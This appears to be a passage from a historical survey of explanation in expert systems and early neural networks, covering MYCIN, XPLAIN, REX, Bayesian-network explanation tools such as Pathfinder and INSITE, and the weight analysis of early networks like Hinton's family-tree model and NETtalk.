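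MYCIN, like NEOMYCIN, could ask whether a patient was a compromised host. In a consultation that Clancey prints, the user types WHY three times. MYCIN replies that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed, that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids, and that steroids bear on which organism is responsible. Each step is valid, but together they suggest that a physician would ask about a patient's immune system to find out about his medicines. A physician would really ask the broad question because one "no" saves several narrower questions. NEOMYCIN made that habit part of an explicit strategy, so a program could report it. According to *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994), Clancey's later explanation system could answer both why and how questions about the strategy.

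To achieve this clarity, Clancey's group had to spend many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules to work out what each condition was for. Some choices still remained implicit. For instance, NEOMYCIN's meta-rules for picking the next question were in an arbitrary order because nobody had a theory of how to order them.

In 1993, Clancey still thought the framework held up, but he had changed his mind about support. He had once taken a justification to be an objective record of why a rule is true. He now thought people could find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances changed, and that a record of what had gone wrong with the previous version would be more useful. He also wished he had started by giving the students the original MYCIN and challenging them to find cases in the clinic where it failed, and then to explain why.

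### A program that remembers how it was written

None of the expert systems that Clancey examined with his framework contained support knowledge. William Swartout, at M.I.T., was working on this problem with a program called the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Gorry, whose essay had motivated the MYCIN group, had helped develop the program. Digitalis is a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the effective dose is close to the poisonous one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it.

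In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and voice any questions they had. He answered the questions himself and recorded the sessions. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) sorts the questions into groups. Some were about the method, such as how the program calculated a quantity, and the existing explanation routines could handle those. Others were requests for justification. One user read the recommendations and asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, an answer the program could not have given. The program's own questions also confused users, a problem Swartout did not address. One user wondered whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal.

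The old program produced its explanations by translating its code, or a trace of the code, into English. This kept the explanations consistent with the program, but they included everything the computer had to do, even the bookkeeping. After checking for an underactive thyroid, the program reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. It never plainly stated that it was going to lower the dose. It also couldn't explain why the dose should be lower, because only the programmer had needed to know the reason. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe, which one can do well without knowing what the baking powder is for.

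His solution was to have a computer write the program and keep a record of its decisions. The system, XPLAIN, started from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held facts about causes. Both high calcium and low potassium in the blood, for example, increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and this can lead to a fatal disturbance of rhythm. Too much digitalis has the same effect. The domain principles held general methods for treating patients. A component called the writer combined the two:

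1. It began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning.
2. It found a principle for that goal. If some finding in the patient causes a danger that the drug also causes, the program should reduce the dose when the finding is present and otherwise maintain it.
3. It searched the domain model for findings that fitted this pattern, and obtained high calcium and low potassium.
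4. It made a copy of the method for each finding, with the general terms replaced by "digitalis" and by "high calcium" or "low potassium".
5. It then treated the steps of each copy as new goals, such as how to determine whether calcium is high, and continued until it reached operations built into the computer.

The writer saved the tree of goals. When a user typed "why?", another component found the current step in the tree, then looked up the goal above that step and the principle that had produced it. It translated the goal, the causal facts and the method into English, in that order. The principles also marked which steps were only bookkeeping, so that explanations for physicians could omit them. The table condenses replies from both programs.

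| Question | Old Digitalis Advisor | XPLAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Why ask for the calcium level? | The main goal is to begin therapy. This includes checking sensitivities, and the current check is for calcium. | The aim is to anticipate digitalis poisoning. High calcium increases automaticity, so the program lowers the dose if it finds high calcium, just as it does for low potassium. |
| How does the program allow for sensitive patients? | It checks for sensitivity due to calcium, potassium, heart muscle damage, low oxygen, thyroid function and age, then computes a factor. | It looks for findings that cause a dangerous change which extra digitalis also causes, and reduces the dose if it sees one. The findings are high calcium and low potassium. |

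The first XPLAIN reply mentions potassium because the user had already asked about it. The system kept track of what it had explained, shortened the new answer and pointed out the similarity.

The causal facts in XPLAIN's justifications determined what the program contains, so the justifications are more than plausible medicine added afterwards. But the causal reasoning took place when the writer produced the program, and the finished program doesn't repeat it for each patient. The justifications therefore give an accurate account of how the code was produced, but not of what the program did in a particular run, which a trace records accurately.

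Keeping facts apart from methods also made it possible to reuse the methods. Swartout (1983) notes that most of XPLAIN's principles for anticipating sensitivity would work for any drug, given a new domain model. But someone had to supply the model and the principles in a form that a computer could use, and XPLAIN rewrote major portions of the old program, but not all of it. Wick thought XPLAIN's explanations excellent but better suited to the engineers who build such systems than to the people who use them.

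### Explanations that need not follow the program

Wick and Thompson (1992) propose a different remedy in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*. They regard the trace as a tool for maintaining a system and a poor way to explain it to users, so they suggest treating explanation as a separate problem with its own knowledge, to be solved after the system has reached its answer. Wick distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, which another process builds for the user.

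Their prototype was called REX. As Lacave and Diez describe it, the expert system passed on clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected the ones the explanation should take into account. An explanation module then searched a separate store of knowledge about the subject for concepts that would justify those clues, and a last module put the result into English. The explanation had to fit the clues, but it could connect them by steps the expert system had never taken.

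With the tetracycline rule, the line of reasoning would go from the patient's age to the rejection of the drug. The line of explanation could start and end at the same points but include the drug's effects on bone and teeth, even though the expert system contained no information about either.

### Readable or faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system actually reached its answer. Moore and Paris (1991) listed this first in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, calling it "fidelity", and argued that people cannot trust an explanation without it. They wanted programs to generate explanations directly from the knowledge used to solve problems. If a programmer writes the explanations in advance, they may no longer describe the program after it changes.

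Advocates of reconstruction could point to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and, when asked, fill in the rest from textbooks and general knowledge. Wick suggests that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. Clancey's physicians, who followed sound rules without being able to justify them, seem to support him. If every explanation has to come from the program's own steps, designers may also have to choose a method that users can follow over one that works better. With a separate explainer, they can use the better method and justify its answer with a simpler line of reasoning. A physician deciding whether to give a child tetracycline also learns more from the facts about how the drug affects bone and teeth than from a perfect record of which rule the program tried first.

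This approach can hide errors in the program. Suppose someone mistypes the tetracycline rule so that it covers patients under 80, and the program refuses the drug to a 40-year-old. A faithful explanation would show "under 80", and any physician would spot the mistake. A separate explainer, searching for a good medical reason to withhold tetracycline from this patient, might cite another side effect of the drug. Everything in its account could be true, and the physician would become more confident in a broken program. Swartout had wanted explanations partly so that users could notice when a rule didn't suit an unusual case or when a problem lay outside the program's competence.

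Reconstruction might also catch some errors. If the explainer cannot find a good reason for a conclusion, the conclusion may be wrong. Wick proposes using reconstruction in this way to look for exceptions to rules that a system has learned from experience. This would work only if the explainer could return no explanation and the system reported these failures. A program designed to give every user a satisfying explanation would tend to hide them.

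Moore and Paris thought that faithful explanations could also be easy to read. They helped to build the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which developed ideas from XPLAIN and planned each explanation around what the user already knew. One program made with it advised people on improving code in the language Lisp. It recommended replacing the command SETQ with SETF, because SETF works on any "generalized variable". The program's record of the user indicated that this term would be new to them, so it added a definition. It also stored the plan behind each explanation so that it could interpret follow-up questions. The program took its facts from the expert system's own knowledge, then chose and arranged them to suit the user. This works well when people have written the knowledge in terms that other people understand. It would not help when a method is too complicated for the user to follow,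 which is where Wick thought reconstruction had most to offer.

The argument for faithfulness is stronger whenever people use the explanation to judge the program, as MYCIN's programmers did when they looked for bad rules. A reconstructed explanation can still teach medicine well, as long as nobody mistakes it for a report of what the program did. The same issue has since come up with the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

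Researchers didn't settle on that division. Wick recalls heated arguments at workshops in 1988 and 1990 over whether explanation is a task in its own right, equal to solving the problem. At a workshop in 1993, most participants agreed that it is, and he reports growing acceptance of reconstruction as well. Wick was one of the inventors of reconstruction and so not a neutral source, but the participants concluded only that it could replace access to the system's method in certain explanations, for some classes of user.

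### Twenty auditors

Most of this argument went on without evidence about how users respond to different explanations. Ye and Johnson (1995) noted this shortage in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* and ran a laboratory experiment in which twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered a trace of its steps, a justification of them or an account of its overall strategy, much the same distinctions that Clancey had drawn. Measured by changes in the auditors' beliefs about the conclusions, explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications had the largest effect.

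This supports Clancey and Swartout, who had said that a trace leaves out what people most want to know. Unlike the physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey, who had to imagine what they would like, the auditors were reacting to actual explanations. However, there were only twenty participants, all from one profession. Ye and Johnson expected the findings to apply to other fields where decisions require judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. Arnold, Herbert and colleagues later pointed out in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that such research had relied on simulated systems, which generally explained their advice only after giving it. They also noted that experts and novices tend to choose different types of explanation.

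Acceptance is also an awkward measure of success. An auditor may come to agree with a conclusion because they checked something in the explanation and it was right, or merely because reading an argument for a conclusion makes it easier to believe, and the change in belief looks the same in both cases. To separate them, an experimenter would have to include some wrong advice and count how often the explanations helped people reject it. This matters more because justifications, the most persuasive of the three types, are also the easiest to write without reference to what the program did. Users could therefore be persuaded by explanations that have little to do with the program's reasoning.

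Few working systems used any of these methods. Lacave and Diez, reviewing the field in 2004, found isolated research that had seldom been used in real applications, and judged that most expert systems of the day gave worse explanations than MYCIN had. The extra work of building explanations was probably part of the reason. MYCIN could produce them from its existing rules with little added effort, while NEOMYCIN, XPLAIN and REX all required knowledge that a program didn't need to give good advice.

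## Bayesian networks and the explanation of probable conclusions, 1982–2002

NEOMYCIN, XPLAIN and REX could give better reasons for a rule than MYCIN, but they could not better explain the number attached to it. A physician who asked why the support for an organism came to 0.64 could at most see the multiplication. Critics of this arithmetic argued that it rested on assumptions nobody had examined. Several of them preferred ordinary probability theory, but they had to explain its conclusions to people who don't naturally reason according to its rules.

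### What certainty factors took for granted

MYCIN's builders had offered certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams showed that much of the method was probability theory combined with an assumption that pieces of evidence are independent, both in the whole population and among patients with the disease.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose one patient in 11 has a disease, and a finding supports it with a factor of 0.7. The finding multiplies the probability by eight, from 1/11 to 8/11. If a second finding is independent in both senses, it multiplies the probability again. Since no probability can exceed 1, the second finding can multiply it by at most 11/8, so its own factor must be below 0.04. A physician who supplied 0.7 for one rule and 0.5 for the other would have unknowingly contradicted the model.

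Certainty factors could also rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. Adams thought MYCIN gave good advice despite this because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and did not expect the method to work as well in every field.

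Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that the original definition of a certainty factor also conflicted with the way MYCIN combined them. For example, a hypothesis might have a probability of 0.4 before two findings are considered, one with a factor of 0.7 and the other with a factor of −0.5. Under the definition, if the favourable finding is considered first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then halves to 0.41. If the unfavourable finding is considered first, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's combining formula gives the same result in either order, so it can't follow from the definition.

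Heckerman kept the requirements behind MYCIN's formula but redefined the certainty factor. It now measured how far a finding should change someone's belief in a hypothesis, and it depended only on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. MYCIN's formula fits this definition exactly if the factor for a supporting finding equals 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio. A factor of 0.8 then means the finding is five times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

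This repair still required an assumption of independence. MYCIN's builders wanted rules to be modular, so that the effect of one rule would not depend on what other evidence the program already had. Heckerman proved that this amounts to assuming that findings are independent of one another once one knows whether the hypothesis is true. The assumption generally fails when there are three or more competing hypotheses, as there were whenever MYCIN was used to identify an organism.

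### One effect with two possible causes

A Bayesian network lets its builder decide where to assume independence. Pearl's general formula for the joint probability of variables x₁ to xₙ is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

The house example was one case of this. Every missing arrow is an assumption the builder makes, and if two findings depend on each other, the builder can connect them. Pearl described evidence as spreading through the network in many directions until the beliefs settle into a consistent state. Evidence can therefore travel from an effect back to one cause, and from there affect belief in another.

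Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and never otherwise. Each fault has a probability of 0.1, independently of the other. The chance that the car won't start is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If it doesn't start, the probability of a flat battery rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. Now the driver finds that the tank is empty. The car wouldn't start with an empty tank whether or not the battery was flat, so the failure to start is no longer evidence about the battery, and the probability that the battery is flat returns to 0.1.

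Pearl calls this pattern "explaining away". It also occurs in Charniak's house example. Given the lit porch and the barking, the probability that the family was out was 0.86. Learning that the dog has a bowel problem lowers it to 0.68, the same as with the light alone.

Chained if-then rules handle competing causes badly. One sensible rule is that if the car won't start, the battery may be flat. Another is that if the tank is empty, the car won't start. A program that chains them will treat an empty tank as evidence for a flat battery, because it applies the first rule no matter how it inferred that the car won't start. The programmer can add an exception for empty tanks, but every other possible cause will need its own exception, and the rules will no longer be modular.

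Certainty factors don't solve the problem, because a modular rule has the same factor in every situation. Before anyone tries to start the car, an empty tank has no bearing on whether the battery is flat, so a rule linking the two should have a factor of 0. After the car has failed to start, finding the tank empty should count heavily against a flat battery.

Chaining can also lose evidence altogether. In Heckerman's example, people who like parties tend to be extroverts, and extroverts tend to do social work. A taste for solitary backpacking is evidence against being an extrovert, so it should also make social work less likely. Given only that evidence, however, MYCIN's method draws no conclusion about social work, because the condition of the rule about social work, that the person is an extrovert, now looks false.

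### Adding up the evidence

Many people who built expert systems doubted that anyone could explain probabilistic reasoning. Elsaesser (1987), in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, called this the general belief in artificial intelligence, but pointed out that most rule-based systems didn't explain how a rule changed the certainty of its conclusion either. According to Sember and Zukerman (1989), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, practitioners had largely overlooked Bayesian networks because the networks did not match human inference. Sember and Zukerman explained one variable at a time and distinguished between support from its causes and support from its effects.

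A much older idea breaks a conclusion down into a contribution from each finding. It uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio of the finding to give the new odds. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that ratio, so weights are added rather than multiplied. The table uses logarithms to base 3 because they give whole numbers in this example.

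| Step | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | | | 1:9 | 0.10 |
| First finding | 9 | +2 | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| Second finding | 1/3 | −1 | 1:3 | 0.25 |

The starting odds have a logarithm of −2, and −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to odds of 1:3. The same two findings in the opposite order would first lower the probability from 0.10 to about 0.04 and then raise it to 0.25. A finding's weight is the same in either order, so it is a better figure to show a user than the change in probability, which depends on when the finding arrives.

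Heckerman traces the term "weight of evidence" to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878. Turing and the statistician I. J. Good later arrived at the same quantity independently, and Good wrote about it at length. In 1984 Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones used it in a Glasgow program for diagnosing dyspepsia. The program showed the user a table of the findings for and against its conclusion.

If a program reaches its conclusion by adding weights, such a table explains the conclusion faithfully and is easy to read. But the weights are fixed only if the findings are independent of each other once we know whether the hypothesis is true. If a patient and the patient's husband both report the same fever, adding two full weights counts the fever twice. A network can represent this overlap, but the weight of the second report then depends on whether the first is already known, so no single list of weights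 is correct for every order of findings.

### The most probable story

Pearl also proposed explaining observations by the most probable complete story, such as one in which the family is out and a healthy dog is in the yard. Such a story can be misleading when others are almost as probable, or when the network contains variables that don't matter to the question.

Henrion and Druzdzel (1990) illustrate both problems with an example in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*. Harry is visiting a new acquaintance and starts to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or there may be a cat in the house that has set off his allergy. In their network, the sneezing makes a cold slightly more likely than not, with a probability of 0.52. The story with a cold and no cat has a probability of 0.47, and the one with a cat, an allergy and no cold has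 0.48. The most probable story therefore contains no cold, even though a cold is more likely than not. The rest of the cold's probability comes from a few less likely stories, most of which include both a cold and a cat.

The network also includes a dog, barking and paw marks. Harry hasn't looked for any of these, and while they remain unobserved they don't affect the probability of a cold, but a complete story must specify them. If there is no cat or dog, there are probably no paw marks. If there is a cat, paw marks are about as likely as not, so the cat story splits into two versions of similar probability. In this network, the best complete story with a cold now has a probability of about 0.38, and the best with a cat about 0.24. Including the unobserved paw marks has switched the preferred explanation from the cat to the cold.

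Henrion and Druzdzel's program QIQ leaves out such irrelevant variables. It lists the few most probable scenarios in which Harry has a cold and the few most probable in which he doesn't, and groups the rest together. It then explains why one scenario is more probable than another by mentioning only the events that differ between them, with causes before effects and a "but" before anything surprising. Henrion and Druzdzel suggested that a medical version should also consider each scenario's consequences, since an unlikely scenario in which the patient dies may deserve more space than a likely and harmless one.

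They had based this design on a study in which people reasoned aloud about Harry. Constructing scenarios was the more common strategy, but some people traced the effect of each new piece of evidence from one event to the next, using words like "more likely" and hardly any numbers. Most of them easily worked out that small paw prints make a cold less likely, and that hearing a small dog in the next room makes it more likely again. In the network, the paw prints lower the probability of a cold from 0.52 to about 0.27, and the barking raises it to 0.44.

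The second strategy inspired a method called qualitative propagation, which keeps only the direction of each change. QIQ's explanation of the barking would run as follows:

1. Barking is evidence for a dog.
2. A dog helps to explain the paw marks, so there is less reason to believe in a cat.
3. Without a cat, an allergy is less likely.
4. With an allergy less likely, a cold has to account for more of the sneezing, so it becomes more likely.

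Steps 2 and 4 are both cases of explaining away. Each reverses the direction of the change, so together they leave it positive. Henrion and Druzdzel also worked out when this reversal occurs. If a and b are possible causes of an observed effect c, learning of a lowers the probability of b when

P(c | a, b) × P(c | neither) < P(c | a only) × P(c | b only).

For the car, the left side is 1 × 0 and the right side is 1 × 1, so explaining away applies. The opposite can happen with smoke. If a fire needs both flammable material and a spark, someone who sees smoke and learns that flammable material was present should think a spark more likely.

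The scheme worked only for two-valued variables in networks with at most one path between any two variables. It also did not show how large a change was. Listing scenarios works with more complicated networks, but a user who sees only the leading scenarios can misjudge the total.

### Pathfinder

Pathfinder applied probability to a large practical problem, the diagnosis of lymph-node diseases from tissue under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983. To explain why general pathologists needed help, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, describe a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases. For certain diseases, specialists had to change the diagnosis as much as 65% of the time.

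Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, report that its network contained 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani, the project's main expert, estimated 13,736 of them, and software computed the rest from those. Building the network took about 85 hours.

After a pathologist entered some features, Pathfinder listed the possible diseases with their probabilities and recommended what to look for next. In one consultation it recommended monocytoid cells, a type of immune cell. To justify this, it could draw a bar for each possible answer, showing how that answer would change the probability of early AIDS relative to florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign condition. The balance would move slightly towards hyperplasia if the cells were absent, and strongly towards AIDS if they were present or prominent.

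Each bar in Pathfinder was in effect a weight of evidence for one disease against another. The bars let the pathologist see at a glance how much the observation could matter, along with its cost. MYCIN would have responded to the same question by displaying the text of a rule. However, Pathfinder's bars compared only two diseases at a time and did not explain why AIDS produces such cells.

Heckerman and Nathwani tested two versions of the program. Pathfinder 1 wrongly assumed that all features were independent once the disease was known. In certain diseases, for example, an abundance of rounded structures called follicles makes damage to the spaces between them much more likely. Pathfinder 2 used a network that included such dependencies. A pathologist who had trained with Nathwani entered the features of 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to him. He then rated each version's probabilities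 from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them.

Pathfinder 2 scored about one point higher on average, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Koller's lecture slides report that the full network agreed with an expert panel in 50 of the 53 cases, while the version that assumed independence agreed in 47. Heckerman and Nathwani also weighted the errors by their consequences for patients and found the network at least as accurate as Nathwani himself.

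Because Nathwani had supplied the probabilities, his ratings mainly show how well each version reproduced his own opinions. The reasons for the improvement are more informative. Connections between features helped in eight of the 12 cases where Pathfinder 2 had a clear lead, but the pathologist had entered interdependent features in only three of them. In the other five, Nathwani had given better probabilities because the network let him answer narrower questions. He could estimate the colour of a cell given both the disease and the type of cell, whereas Pathfinder 1 had required him to average over the types in his head.

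### INSITE and its trial

The Pathfinder study measured the quality of the diagnoses but did not test whether the bars helped anyone. Suermondt's program INSITE, described in a 1992 Stanford thesis, produced explanations for any Bayesian network, and Suermondt tested their effect on users.

INSITE measures the influence of a finding by removing it and seeing how the conclusion changes. It also traces the paths of arrows from the findings to the conclusion, and reports which findings and paths support the result and which conflict with it. It presents the answers mostly as graphics, with short text for the details. It was meant for users who were surprised by a conclusion, perhaps because the findings conflicted or because the users disagreed with the people who built the network.

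Removing one finding at a time can be misleading when two findings carry the same information. If two monitors show that a patient is short of oxygen, removing either reading hardly changes the conclusion, so each looks unimportant. Removing them together reveals their influence, but even nine findings form 511 possible groups, so explanations of this kind can require far more computing than the original conclusion.

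In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (1992), Suermondt and Cooper describe a trial with ALARM, a network of 37 variables that interprets monitor readings during surgery. Six residents and seven medical students each assessed ten short cases. They gave a first opinion, consulted ALARM, and then gave a second. For half of the cases they could also use explanations from INSITE, which produced 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

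| Result after using the computer | ALARM alone | ALARM with INSITE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a smaller share | 13 | 16 |
| At least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Planned actions showed more confidence | 19 | 31 |
| Planned actions showed less confidence | 10 | 4 |
| User rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |

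The explanations mainly stopped people from adding wrong diagnoses. Users didn't find the advice any more helpful with explanations, though they sometimes rated its presentation as clearer. They also seemed more critical of ALARM's model after seeing how it worked. Suermondt and Cooper call this last difference significant, but the evidence is weak, since a difference that large had a 0.10 probability of arising by chance. The tests also treated the 65 assessments in each group as independent, although they came from only 13 people.

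A more serious limitation is that Suermondt and Cooper chose cases that ALARM got right, so as not to mislead anyone, which meant that agreeing with the computer was the same as being correct. The trial shows that explanations made good advice more effective. Like the experiment with auditors, it did not test whether explanations would help people reject bad advice. Suermondt and Cooper listed this first among their questions for future study.

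### Named variables are not enough

People often call Bayesian networks transparent because a reader can see the variables and how they are connected. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) classify Bayesian models as transparent, but warn that a relationship may involve too many variables for people to follow.

All of Pathfinder's features had medical names, and its builders carefully checked the probabilities. But they changed some figures late in the project without keeping others consistent with them, and they found one of these errors only when Pathfinder 2 did worse than the simpler version on a test case. The names would have helped someone understand the error once they had found it, but not find it among 74,854 numbers.

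Small networks are hard to follow too. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested 124 people, most with little or no experience of such networks. After a tutorial, everyone answered questions about two small networks with named variables. One group saw only a standard display, while the other groups also had explanations in words, in colours and animations, or in both.

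One network concerned an imaginary skin condition. People who visit a certain beach are more likely to get the condition and to use a certain sunscreen. In one version of the story, learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of the condition by 28 percentage points. The route through the beach adds 32 points, and the direct route from the sunscreen to the condition subtracts 4. The arrows in the diagram show both routes, but not that their effects are opposite or which is stronger.

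All three kinds of explanation helped people judge the effect of a finding, the effect of one cause on the evidence for another, and the contribution of each route. The average gain was between 0.21 and 0.51 of a mark per question. The explanations did not help when people had to reason about a route themselves to predict the effect of a new finding. The standard display was less useful than real software because participants could not enter findings or inspect the probability tables. The researchers had also written the explanations by hand. Still, participants without explanations did clearly worse, even though they could read every name in the diagram.

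Few other tests have measured understanding. Elsaesser's early results suggested that explanations improved untrained users' understanding. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) describes a survey that asked people to interpret four kinds of explanation, because researchers still knew very little about how well people understood them. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024), most participants found diagrams very helpful alongside the text, but many had a technical background and the network was small.

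### Observing a light and switching it on

The sunscreen raises the probability of the skin condition because it is evidence of a visit to the beach. Putting it on at home doesn't take anyone there, so the only effect left is the direct one, which is slightly protective. Someone who stopped using it after reading that it raises the probability would be making a mistake.

In the 1990s Pearl developed a general account of this difference between observing a variable and setting it. Setting a variable from outside, which Pearl calls an intervention, overrides whatever normally determines its value. To represent this in the network, one deletes the arrows pointing to the variable and fixes its value, leaving everything else unchanged. This assumes that a change to one mechanism leaves the others intact, which Lacave and Diez call invariance.

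In the house example, seeing the porch light on raises the probability that the family is out from 0.15 to 0.68. Suppose that a neighbour with a remote control switches it on instead. Pearl writes this as do(light on). The light no longer depends on the family, so its term disappears from the formula:

P(f, b, d, h | do(light on)) = P(f) × P(b) × P(d | f, b) × P(h | d).

If the neighbour lets the dog out, the probability that the family is out stays at 0.15, and barking is no longer evidence that they have left. The probability of barking still rises to 0.70, because setting a cause changes its effects.

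These answers depend on the arrows pointing from causes to effects, which the laws of probability don't require. Someone could draw the arrow from the light to the family, give the light a prior probability of 0.1325, and adjust the remaining figures to match. The new network would have the same variables and give the same answer to every question about observations. But it would predict that if the neighbour switched on the light, the probability that the family is out would rise to 0.68. No record of lights and absences, however long, could show which network is right, so someone would have to know how porch lights work or experiment with the switch.

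## Looking inside small neural networks, 1986–1996

Unlike the variables in a Bayesian network, the hidden units of a trained neural network have no names, so researchers who wanted to explain a network first had to work out what its hidden units did. Most early networks trained with backpropagation were tiny, and in at least one case a person could follow the entire computation.

### An algorithm read from the weights

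Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical, meaning that it was the same in both directions. No single input is evidence either way, so the network needs hidden units. Training went through the 64 possible rows 1,425 times. Two hidden units were enough, and these are the weights from the inputs to one of them:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
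|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Weight divided by 3.6, rounded | 4 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −4 |

Inputs at equal distances from the middle have weights of the same size and opposite sign, so they cancel if both are on. A symmetrical row such as 101101 gives 4 + 2 − 2 − 4 = 0.

Asymmetrical rows must also give a total other than zero, which cancelling in pairs doesn't guarantee. If all the weights were the same size, the asymmetrical row 100100 would give zero, because inputs 1 and 4 have opposite signs and would cancel. The sizes 1, 2 and 4 prevent this because the eight possible patterns in the left half give eight different whole numbers, from −1 to 6. The unit turns the left half into a number, does the same for the right half read backwards, and subtracts the second number from the first. For 100111, the left half gives 4 and the reversed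 right half, 111, gives 5, so the total is −1.

The second hidden unit has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, so it receives about +1 for this row, or 3.6 on the original scale, and turns on. Both units are needed because one detects positive differences and the other negative ones. Each has a weight of −8.8 to the output unit, which also has a constant input of 6.4. When both hidden units are off, the output unit is on, which indicates symmetry. When one is fully on, the total input to the output unit is 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4, so the output unit turns off.

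This explanation accounts for every weight between the inputs and the hidden units, and anyone can check it by arithmetic on all 64 rows. It doesn't explain why training produced weights of these sizes, since 1, 3 and 9 would also give each half-row its own number. The explanation depended on the network having only two hidden units to examine.

### A family tree in six units

The symmetry detector's inputs had no meaning beyond their positions. Geoffrey Hinton wanted to know whether a network could find useful categories among things people have concepts for. The simplest way to represent such things is to give each its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. Similar concepts can then have similar patterns, so changing the weights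 for one also affects the others. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenter had usually chosen the patterns.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network to form its own representations of the people in two family trees. The trees, one English and one Italian, had the same shape and 24 people in all. Twelve relations, such as father, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts about them. Given a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to turn on the output units for everyone who fitted, in this case both of Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input carried no information about which people were alike. But the 24 person units fed into a layer of only six, which forced the network to find a more compact code.

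Hinton drew the weights from the 24 people to each of the six units as black and white rectangles, with larger rectangles for larger weights. Some units encoded categories that nobody had given the network. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level of activity, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

None of the six units that encoded people represented their sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that the relation already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman. One of the six units that encoded relations represented only the sex of the answer. A person listing the important facts about relatives would probably have included sex, but training produces the categories a task needs, which may not be the ones an observer expects.

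These categories let the network store general rules instead of separate facts. A later unit might become active when the first person is old and the relation, such as "husband", links people of the same age, and then favour old people as answers. Hinton called this a micro-inference. He avoided the question of whether the network understood "old" by pointing out that one can list the people for whom a unit is active.

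Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and tested it on four he had held back. One run got all four right and another got three. In every test case the output also weakly indicated the corresponding person in the other family. This supports his reading of the weights, because most of the six units ignored nationality and so gave the two counterparts similar patterns. Four facts make a very small test, though, and such networks generalised poorly when many more were held back.

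Hinton also tried to make the network easier to interpret by shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. The network needed 573 passes through the facts to reach a negligible error without this shrinkage, and Hinton trained it for 1,500 passes with it. He still named only three of the six person units.

### NETtalk and its vowels

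*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that learned to produce the sound of the middle letter in a window of seven. The standard network had 29 input units for each letter position, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. It had 18,629 weights, including the units' adjustable thresholds.

When trained on a child's transcribed speech, the network at first distinguished only vowels from consonants and produced a kind of babble. After ten passes through the text, listeners could understand it. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the 1,000 most common words, chose 77% of the sounds correctly across a dictionary of 20,012 words. Random changes to the weights showed that each needed only about four bits of precision, or about 80,000 bits for the standard network. The dictionary took nearly two million bits, so the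 network can't have stored all those words. It must have been using regularities in English spelling, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg wanted to know how it represented them.

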